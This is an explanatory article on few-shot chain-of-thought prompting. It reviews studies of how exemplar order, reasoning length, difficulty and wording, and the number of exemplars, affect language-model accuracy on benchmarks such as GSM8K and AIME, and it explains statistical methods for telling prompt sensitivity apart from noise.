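# How example order, reasoning length, difficulty and wording affect few-shot chain-of-thought prompting

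## What a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt contains and what its writer chooses

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is a way of using a language model, a program that predicts text, to solve problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. The user gives the model a text, called a prompt, that begins with a few solved problems, each with its reasoning written out, and ends with the problem the user wants solved. The model continues the text in the same way, writing its reasoning and then an answer. The user does not retrain or otherwise change the model.

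The prompt's writer creates those solved problems, orders them and decides how fully to explain each one. Two careful people will write different prompts for the same task, and the same model may get noticeably more questions right with one than with the other.

Each solved problem in the prompt is called an exemplar, and the written reasoning inside it is called its rationale. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a survey by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), describes an exemplar as a triple of problem, rationale and answer. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting uses no exemplars, and the user only adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

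### How a model continues a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the standard formulation, in which the probability of a whole continuation $y_1 \dots y_n$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these single predictions:

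$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor, and the exemplars reach the model only as part of $x$. Moving an exemplar or changing a word in it therefore changes $x$ and can shift every probability after it. Often the shift is too small to matter. But the model's own earlier tokens also appear in every later factor, so a different word near the start of a solution can lead to a different solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models which generate text one token at a time have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, and that a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable.

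The decoding method is the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same model and prompt give the same output every time. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token only, not of the whole sequence. Suppose a solution can open with "First" (probability 0.6) or "There" (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "First" and 0.9 after "There". Greedy decoding takes "First" and produces a solution of probability 0.30, although the best one starting with "There" has probability 0.36. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change to the prompt can change which one is picked and lead to a different solution.

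The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

### Adding rationales to the examples

Examples in prompts are older than chain-of-thought prompting. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested them at scale on OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples of a task, each an input with the desired output, followed by one more input for the model to complete. They called this the few-shot setting, and used "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples.

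Few-shot prompts whose exemplars contain only a question and an answer worked poorly on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the format but added a rationale between the question and the answer of each exemplar. Their opening illustration uses a test question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the exemplar gave only its answer. When the same exemplar also showed its arithmetic, the model worked through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

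Wei and colleagues wrote eight arithmetic exemplars by hand, on subjects such as trees, parked cars, chocolates and golf balls. None needs more than two calculations. They did not tune the exemplars, and they chose eight because the input was limited to 1,024 tokens. They used the same eight on every arithmetic benchmark except one with multiple-choice questions. Many later studies used these exemplars as a baseline.

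Each of the eight exemplars ends with the words "The answer is" and a number. The model usually copies this ending, so a program can score its output. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) scored arithmetic outputs by reading the first number after those words. An exemplar therefore shows the model both a format and a way of reasoning, and a change in accuracy can come from either. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often failed to produce a final answer that a program could read.

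The rationale has to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), using GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics questions. The model solved 6.5% of the questions without rationales and 14.3% with them. When the exemplars gave the answer before the reasoning, it solved 6.1%. The formula above suggests that this is because the model has already produced its answer when it writes the reasoning, so the reasoning cannot affect the answer. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it solved 6.4%, so extra length without content did not help this model.

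### How large the original effect was

In the best-known result, Wei and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Codex (code-davinci-002) solved 19.7% of the GSM8K test questions with exemplars that had no rationales, and 63.1% with the original eight exemplars. The difference is 43.4 percentage points ("points" from here on), or about 570 of the 1,319 questions. PaLM 540B, Google's largest model at the time, went from 17.9% to 56.9%.

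These numbers are old, but they help in judging the size of later differences. One percentage point on GSM8K is about 13 questions, so a reordering or rewording that moves accuracy by three points changes the net number of correct answers by about 40. That is roughly a fourteenth of the change from adding the rationales for Codex.

Even in 2022, rationales did not always help. Adding them lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA on GSM8K from 3.2% to 1.6%. It also lowered Codex's accuracy on questions that need only one calculation from 93.1% to 91.8%. Wei and colleagues concluded that rationales help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, and the model is large.

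Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, and Wang and colleagues then showed how much accuracy depends on that choice. Their method, self-consistency, samples many solutions to the same question, 40 in their main experiments, and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. They expected correct solutions to agree on the answer even when their reasoning differs, and mistaken ones to arrive at a variety of answers. With the original eight exemplars, PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%, and code-davinci-002 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. Both gained 17.9 points with no change to the prompt, though the method required generating 40 solutions for each question. Two prompts therefore can't be compared by accuracy if one was tested with greedy decoding and the other with self-consistency.

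The two papers also report different greedy decoding results for code-davinci-002, 60.1% in one and 63.1% in the other, although both name the same model, eight exemplars and decoding method. This three-point difference is as large as many reported effects of prompt design.

### Four ways to alter one exemplar

Take a short exemplar about a baker, and suppose that it stands first among eight. Its writer can change it in four ways.

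| Change | Question | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | The baker made 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. After selling 9, the baker has 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 |
| Moved | The same question, now eighth, just before the problem to be solved | The same | 15 |
| More steps | The same | There are 4 trays. Each tray holds 6 rolls. So the baker has 4 × 6 = 24 rolls at first. The baker then sells 9 of them. 24 − 9 = 15. So 15 rolls are left. | 15 |
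| Harder question | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 rolls, then packs the rest in bags of 5 and sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much do the bags bring in? | The baker made 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. After selling 9, the baker has 24 − 9 = 15. These fill 15 / 5 = 3 bags. The bags bring in 3 × 3 = 9 dollars. | 9 |
| Reworded | The same as the first | 4 trays with 6 on each is 4 × 6 = 24. Take away the 9 that went, and 24 − 9 = 15 remain. | 15 |

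Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, named the corresponding factors order, complexity, diversity and style. They argued that all four make prompts laborious to write by hand, and built a system, Automate-CoT, to select exemplars automatically. But Wei and colleagues had earlier found that order mattered little on most tasks, and that rationales by three different writers all worked better than no rationales.

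Shum and colleagues use "complexity" and "diversity" differently from Yu and colleagues. For Shum and colleagues, complexity is the number of reasoning steps (they also say "hops") in an exemplar, and diversity is the combination of simple and complex exemplars within one prompt, such as six easy ones and two hard ones. Diversity in this sense is a property of the set, so the harder baker question is not diverse by itself, though putting it among seven easy questions changes the mix. Plainer terms for these two ideas are "reasoning length" and "difficulty mix". In Yu and colleagues' survey, complexity is the difficulty of a problem, and diversity is how much the problems in a prompt differ from one another.

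Length and difficulty are also hard to separate in practice. The harder baker question needed a rationale with four calculations instead of two. An experimenter who swaps in harder questions will usually lengthen the reasoning too, so any gain could come from either change.

The number of steps in a rationale depends on what counts as a step. The longer baker rationale has six sentences and the original has two, but both contain two calculations, so the longer one has three times as many steps only if each sentence counts as one. Xiao and Zhu note that reasoning can be divided into steps in many ways, and they count sentences in their own example for simplicity. Readers can use a claim that "nine-step" exemplars work better only if they know how the steps were counted.

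Yu and colleagues also discuss how many exemplars the writer of a prompt should include, how closely they should resemble the question at hand, and whether their reasoning has to be correct. A clean test of any one of the four changes in the table holds these choices fixed.

### The benchmarks

Researchers measure the effect of a prompt on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. A few recur constantly:

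- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, has grade-school word problems by human writers. They take two to eight steps, and the test set has 1,319 of them.
- SVAMP has 1,000 elementary word problems. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) showed that they were harder for the models of the time than earlier problems of the same type; the best model reached 43.8%.
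- MAWPS is an older collection of simple word problems. Its subsets run from SingleOp, with one calculation per question, to MultiArith, with several.
- MATH ranges from elementary to advanced mathematics. It has 5,000 test problems, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), which itself used a subset of 500 to test its verifiers.
- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that leave the intermediate steps unstated, such as whether a pear would sink in water.
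- Coin flip asks whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone.
- Last-letter concatenation asks for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk".

Wei and colleagues made up the last two as toy tasks. They are useful because an experimenter can lengthen them at will, for instance by showing exemplars with two-word names and then testing on four-word names.

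All of these scores normally count correct final answers, not correct reasoning. This is reasonable on GSM8K because a model rarely reaches the right number by accident. When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA 137B, nearly all had sound reasoning. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gets about half the questions right, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the exemplars taught the model anything about the steps.

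### Kinds of model

The same prompt can be used with three quite different kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with the responses they want. According to Xiao and Zhu, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, sometimes fewer, which is tiny compared with the original training. The tuned model can often handle a new task from an instruction alone.

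A reasoning model has had further training, typically by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many solutions and gets a reward for correct ones. It writes out long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt contains no rationale to imitate. Xiao and Zhu's examples are OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025). They say such models can check their own steps and fix mistakes, which the models that Cobbe and colleagues described in 2021 could not do.

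Most of the early work on exemplars predates reasoning models. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 used Codex, PaLM, LaMDA and versions of GPT-3, which newer models have since replaced. Each accuracy figure from those years applies to one model at one date, and readers who see it quoted without both may apply it to systems that nobody tested.

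## Whether a given model needs worked examples

If a model solves as many questions without exemplars as with them, the exemplars' order, length, difficulty and wording do not matter, so it is worth testing the model without exemplars before spending time on refining them. Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether models still need exemplars, and much of the disagreement comes from how well the researchers prompted and scored the models without them.

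### Instruction-tuned models on mathematics

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and to mark its final answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

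At first, the original eight exemplars beat the zero-shot prompt on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues then noticed that common evaluation software takes the last number in the output as the answer. In one zero-shot output, the model had boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software took 12. When they scored the boxed number instead, the zero-shot prompt beat the exemplars. They corrected only the zero-shot scores in this comparison, which biases it in favor of zero-shot. But they used the corrected scoring for every prompt in their later tests, and zero-shot still matched or beat eight exemplars in most settings.

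They also blanked out parts of the exemplars to see what had raised the uncorrected scores. Accuracy fell as they replaced more of the text with "xxx", and it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level once they had replaced everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". The exemplars had mostly shown the models how to end their output so that the software could read it.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) had found a sign of this three years earlier. It tried exemplars from a multiple-choice test of common sense on arithmetic questions. They helped a lot when the arithmetic questions were also multiple-choice, and much less when the answer was a number. In both cases, simply telling the model to think step by step worked better.

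The original eight exemplars may be too easy for newer models. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of picking exemplars from the benchmarks' training questions, but few of the resulting prompts beat zero-shot. On GSM8K, those that did gained around 0.2 points, or about three questions. Exemplars with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally did better than the ordinary ones and beat zero-shot in a few settings, such as with Qwen2.5-72B on MATH.

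Three weaker models, however, gained significantly from exemplars even with corrected scoring: Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model needs exemplars, since the older 7B models benefited from them and the newer 1.5B model did not.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the exemplars. Their best evidence is that replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX", or shuffling the words, made little difference in most settings. But their error counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K show that the exemplars did affect what the model wrote, though they hurt about as often as they helped. The model got 183 questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions, so adding the exemplars fixed 92 answers and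 broke 91.

### Reasoning models with one to five exemplars

DeepSeek advises against including examples in prompts for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. They give no figures for this. In an appendix, they write more cautiously that few-shot rationales "may hurt" the model. They converted three benchmarks that normally include examples to zero-shot tests, but kept three examples for DROP, a test of reasoning over documents.

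Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, report that OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. They then measured the effect of exemplars on three Qwen3 models and two distilled DeepSeek models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The exemplars were long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, a search program picked the exemplars with the most similar questions.

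All five models lost accuracy when given worked examples, and lost more as the number of examples grew. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

To find where the harm arises, Wang, Liang and colleagues split the model's output into its reasoning $z$ and its answer $y$. For a question $x$ and a set of exemplars $\mathcal{D}$,

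$$p(y, z \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = p(z \mid x, \mathcal{D})\, p(y \mid x, z, \mathcal{D})$$

The exemplars are in the prompt both when the model writes its reasoning and when it writes its answer, so they can harm either step or both. The researchers let a model write its reasoning with one exemplar in the prompt, then removed the exemplar before the model wrote its answer. The model did better than with the ordinary one-exemplar prompt but worse than with no exemplar, so at least part of the harm seems to occur in the reasoning.

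One proposed cause is that the model copies steps from an exemplar that only looks similar. The other is that it fails to carry over the useful method. In an example of the second, the exemplar ruled out adjacent pairs, while the test question allowed pairs of neighbouring chairs and ruled out only three in a row. The model applied the rule for pairs anyway.

Wang, Liang and colleagues' example of copying is less convincing. The test question asks about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The two sums add up to 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and no unequal split of these digits meets both conditions. Yet they call this conclusion a misapplied idea from the exemplar.

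Wang, Liang and colleagues had the model compare a worked example with the new question, note which ideas carry over, and then solve the question without seeing the example's solution. With added rounds of self-correction, this raised a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's score on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 51.3%. But a majority vote over 32 ordinary answers, which took roughly as many model calls, reached 52.0%.

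### A study with the opposite result

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, concluded that worked examples do help reasoning models. They tested five distilled DeepSeek models and two others on six mathematics benchmarks with three prompts: the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question with five worked examples. By their count, one of the last two prompts beat the question alone in 72% of cases.

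Ge and colleagues also counted "reflections", places where the model interrupts itself with a remark such as "Wait". On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections per question when given only the question. With five exemplars, it averaged 2.6, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The researchers think the exemplars curbed overthinking.

These gains look much less impressive beside DeepSeek's own results. The table gives AIME 2024 accuracy in percent. The last column comes from Guo and colleagues, who mention exemplars for only one of their benchmarks, DROP.

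| Distilled model | Question alone | "Step by step" | One exemplar | Five exemplars | DeepSeek's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama 8B | 36.7 | 3.3 | not reported | 23.3 | 50.4 |

Every model did worse in Ge and colleagues' tests than in DeepSeek's, even with its best prompt. Two details of the set-up probably explain much of the gap. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, which Guo and colleagues found makes long reasoning more repetitive, whereas DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and averaged the results. They also gave the Qwen-based models a bare template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". A model that writes "Wait" hundreds of times may be stuck in a loop, and a short worked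 example could help by stopping the loop. On MATH, many of the correct answers produced with worked examples contained only about 100 tokens of reasoning, so the models seem to have copied the examples' brevity.

The Llama-based model fits this explanation. Its template used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which are closer to a normal conversation. Given only the question, it did far better than the other models, and adding five exemplars made it worse. But this is only one model, and its drop on AIME 2024 from 36.7% to 23.3% is a difference of four questions out of 30.

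The same caution applies to Ge and colleagues' finding that one exemplar works best. The 32B model solved 17 questions with one exemplar, 12 with two, 9 with three and 13 with four, which doesn't look like a steady trend. On GSM8K, the same model scored 82.7% with the question alone, 83.2% with five exemplars and 92.0% with "Let's think step by step".

### From 16 to 128 exemplars

Models now accept much longer prompts than the 1,024 tokens that limited the original eight exemplars. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 exemplars and compared four instruction-tuned models with four reasoning models on simple classification tasks, mathematics, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. The rationales came from the datasets, not from the models.

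On classification, instruction-tuned models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. On reasoning tasks, their accuracy was unstable and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B. A repeat on MATH's geometry questions averaged accuracy over five orders of the examples. Qwen2.5-14B went from 58.4% with 16 examples to 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its results varied so much with the order that the rise is hard to interpret.

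Chung and colleagues report that reasoning models generally improve with more exemplars. For example, Qwen3-14B scored 66.18% on geometry with 16 exemplars and 73.07% with 128, and it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens with the larger set. With reasoning switched off, it scored only 65.76% with the same 128 exemplars.

The full results are more mixed. These are accuracies in percent with the exemplars in their original order, rather than the order Chung and colleagues' method produces. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 is the newest model they tested.

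| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| gpt-5.2 | Geometry | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| gpt-5.2 | Number theory | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| gpt-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

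All of Qwen3-14B's gain in geometry came between 64 and 128 exemplars, and gpt-5.2 gained nothing on the same task. On DetectiveQA, gpt-5.2 improved and Qwen3-14B got worse. Qwen3-14B's gain in number theory is better supported. When Chung and colleagues drew a new set of exemplars and averaged over five orders, the model's score still rose, from 86.3% to 88.1%, 88.9% and then 91.2%.

Their tables start at 16 exemplars, so they show whether adding more helps, but not whether 128 exemplars work better than none.

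### Whether the rationales matter at all

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models use the reasoning in the worked examples. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the rationales with a copy of the first one, so nearly every question was paired with reasoning about a different problem.

With 16 exemplars, replacing the proper rationales with the copies did no harm. Qwen3-8B scored 57.62% either way, and Qwen3-14B scored 66.17% with the proper rationales and 67.01% with the copies. With 128 exemplars, the copies lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.5 points (from 73.07% to 70.56%) and Qwen3-8B's by about 1.3 points (from 67.01% to 65.76%).

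Chung and colleagues take the drop as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the rationales, but the evidence is fairly thin. MATH has 479 geometry test questions, so the two losses amount to 12 questions and 6. The smaller model also kept most of its gain from extra exemplars when the rationales were replaced. Between 16 and 128 exemplars, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 8.1 points with useless rationales and 9.4 with proper ones. Qwen3-14B's rose by 3.6 and 6.9. Something other than the matching rationales, perhaps the questions and answers themselves, must account for the gains that remained with useless rationales.

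Wrong rationales caused no loss at 16 exemplars, which is the more useful result for anyone whose prompt has 16 or fewer. If wrong rationales work as well as right ones, improving the right ones is unlikely to help. This result comes from two reasoning models on one task, and a weaker model may well depend more on its rationales.

### Tasks that are hard to describe

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, where the question itself tells the model what to do. Examples can help much more when the task depends on a convention. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of approval. The model got 76.77% right with no examples and 91.29% with 30, so few-shot prompting does not make it worse at every task. The examples probably helped because the line between two neighbouring levels is somewhat arbitrary, and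 examples show where it lies.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar benefit in newer models. The models had to work out which word lies two steps to the right in a small network of fruit names. Their instructions were to complete the pattern and reply with one word and no explanation. GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. This was not chain-of-thought prompting, since the models could not write out any reasoning, but it shows that examples can still help a 2026 model identify the task.

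Exemplars seldom change whether step-by-step reasoning helps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that the same datasets benefited from it with and without exemplars. The one exception was a task of assigning people to teams, where the exemplars clarified a complicated final step described in the instructions.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies of distilled DeepSeek models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because exemplars can improve a prompt that works badly and still harm one that works well. With no exemplars, the 7B model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 in Ge and colleagues' tests and 42.0% on AIME 2025 in Wang, Liang and colleagues' tests. The two years' questions differ, but DeepSeek itself reported 55.5% on AIME 2024, which suggests that 6.7% is unusually low.

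Some of the harm that Wang, Liang and colleagues measured may come from close but misleading exemplars, because the team picked those most similar to each test question. Chung and colleagues found that on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar exemplars did worse than either the least similar ones or an unselected set. In one of their cases, the exemplar and the test question were both about right-angled triangles, but the exemplar relied on 60-degree angles that the test question didn't have. A more varied set might do less damage.

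The number of exemplars could also affect whether they help. In one study, accuracy fell as the number rose from zero to three, while in another it often rose between 16 and 128. Accuracy may dip and then recover as exemplars are added, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models, benchmarks and selection methods.

For current instruction-tuned and reasoning models on mathematics, I would start by assuming that a good zero-shot prompt works at least as well as a few worked examples.

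 The case for exemplars is stronger for weak or old models and for tasks that instructions describe poorly.

### Scoring base models

Few-shot prompts remain useful for base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. Telling them to reason step by step and box the answer may have little effect, but worked examples present the task as text to continue. Cheng and colleagues' case for zero-shot prompting does not extend to base models, which they left out of their study because in early trials these models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction.

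Developers still publish base-model scores, partly to show what later training adds. Guo and colleagues report scores for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model they built DeepSeek-R1 from, alongside those of the finished models. On DROP, with three examples, the base model scored 89.0 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.2. Many benchmarks also come with few-shot prompts, so the team had to rewrite three of them for DeepSeek-R1. When a base model's few-shot score is compared with a reasoning model's zero-shot score, the prompts differ as well as the models.

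### A procedure for deciding

1. For a base model, use exemplars. The choices about order, length, difficulty and wording all apply.
2. For any other model, first write a good zero-shot prompt. State the task and the answer format, and use the developer's recommended chat format and decoding settings.
3. Read some of the outputs. Check that the scoring program finds the answers, and that the model is neither looping nor running out of tokens.
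4. Add a few varied exemplars and compare the two prompts on a validation set (questions kept apart from the final test), with the same instruction, decoding and scoring.
5. If the exemplars help, look at which answers changed. If the gain is only in format, try a clearer format instruction instead.
6. If the task rests on a convention that is hard to put into words, try a larger number of examples before giving up on them.
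7. If there is still no gain larger than the noise, leave the exemplars out, and repeat the check when the model changes.

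## How to measure sensitivity and separate it from noise

Almost any edit to a prompt, such as reordering or rewriting its exemplars, changes its measured accuracy a little. The change is informative only if it is larger than the differences that occur between equally good prompts.

A controlled test varies one thing and keeps enough detail to estimate the noise:

1. Fix the model and its version, the decoding settings, the limit on output length, the instruction, and the program that extracts the answers.
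2. Choose one factor to vary, such as the order, and leave everything else in the exemplars alone.
3. Draw about ten variants at random before looking at any scores.
4. Score every variant on the same questions, and save whether each single answer was right, not only the average.
5. Run one variant several times without changing it.

The fifth step is a control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar one, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them is noise.

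### A grid of exemplar sets and orders

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one design to measure sensitivity to both the choice of exemplars and their order. For each model and task, they drew 10 sets of exemplars, put each set in 10 orders, and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions. Their GSM8K prompts had eight exemplars each.

To use the same order with different sets, they sorted each set's exemplars alphabetically (for classification tasks, by label first) and defined an order as a fixed reshuffling of the sorted list. For example, "order 3" might put the fifth exemplar on the list first and the second one last in every set.

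Write $a_{s,o}$ for the accuracy of set $s$ in order $o$, with $M$ sets and $P$ orders. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets:

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \mathrm{std}(a_{s,1}, \dots, a_{s,P})$$

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over the orders:

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{o=1}^{P} \mathrm{std}(a_{1,o}, \dots, a_{M,o})$$

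Their ratio is $r = \text{selection sensitivity} / \text{order sensitivity}$. A made-up grid with three sets and three orders shows the calculation, with accuracies in percent:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60 | 62 | 61 | 1.0 |
| Set B | 66 | 64 | 65 | 1.0 |
| Set C | 63 | 63 | 66 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | |

Order sensitivity is the average of the last column, 1.2 points. Selection sensitivity is the average of the bottom row, 2.2 points, and $r$ is about 1.8.

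Li and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 to mean that order and selection matter equally. But both standard deviations include whatever noise affects every cell of the grid, so the ratio would also be about 1 if neither mattered. Selection sensitivity also includes some effect of order, because a new set puts different exemplars in every position. Squared standard deviations add, so subtracting the squares gives a rough correction. On GSM8K, the averages over all models were 1.39 points for order and 2.20 for selection, which leaves $\sqrt{2.20^2 - 1.39^2} \approx 1.7$ points for selection itself.

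These figures are standard deviations. The gap between the best and worst of ten orders is typically about three times as large, so a standard deviation of 1.39 points corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 points.

### How much spread can come from single answers flipping

A model gets some questions right and others wrong regardless of example order. For the rest, changing the order can change whether the answer is right. These flips change the score even if no order is generally better than another.

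Take one exemplar set and put it in a random order. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model solves question $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it solves the question over all possible orders. The variance of $X_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero for a question the model always solves or never solves and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at $p_i = 0.5$. The accuracy over $n$ questions is the average of the $X_i$, and its variance is

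$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\right]$$

An order that is better in general raises the chance of success on many questions together, which makes the second sum positive. If the questions vary independently, the second sum is zero and only item-level noise remains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)$$

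Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same expression for random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. Wang notes that it holds when each question gets its own seed, but not for the seed of a training run, which affects every answer the model later gives. An exemplar order is like a training seed in that all the questions share it, so independence needs to be tested.

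An order sensitivity of 1.39 points on 500 questions corresponds to a variance of $0.0139^2 \approx 0.000193$. For item-level noise alone to produce this variance, the average value of $p_i(1-p_i)$ would have to be 500 times as large, or about 0.097. This would happen if the order decided 39% of the questions like a coin toss and had no effect on the rest, or if every question had a $p_i$ of about 0.89 or 0.11.

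Two random orders disagree on question $i$ when one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, which has probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. When $p_i(1-p_i)$ averages 0.097, two orders disagree on about 19% of the questions, or 97 of the 500. That much disagreement is plausible, because when Cheng and colleagues added eight exemplars to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, 14% of its GSM8K answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with almost no net effect on accuracy.

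If $d$ is the share of questions on which two orders disagree, the standard deviation from item-level noise is $\sqrt{d/2n}$. In points:

| Disagreement | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The largest possible average disagreement is 50%, so item-level noise on 500 questions cannot exceed about 2.24 points. On GSM8K, none of the 15 models in the grid study had an order sensitivity above this limit, but six had a selection sensitivity above it. Item-level noise could in principle account for all of the GSM8K order results, but not for those six selection results.

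### Variance shares and general effects

Some studies report the share of variance that comes from the prompt, which is easy to mistake for evidence that some prompts are better. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered test prompts without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos or rewording the question. They recorded right and wrong answers in a table of questions by alterations, and split the variance into two parts:

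$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the questions' average success rates, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance within a question. They found that $V_{\text{prompt}}$ could make up half of the total.

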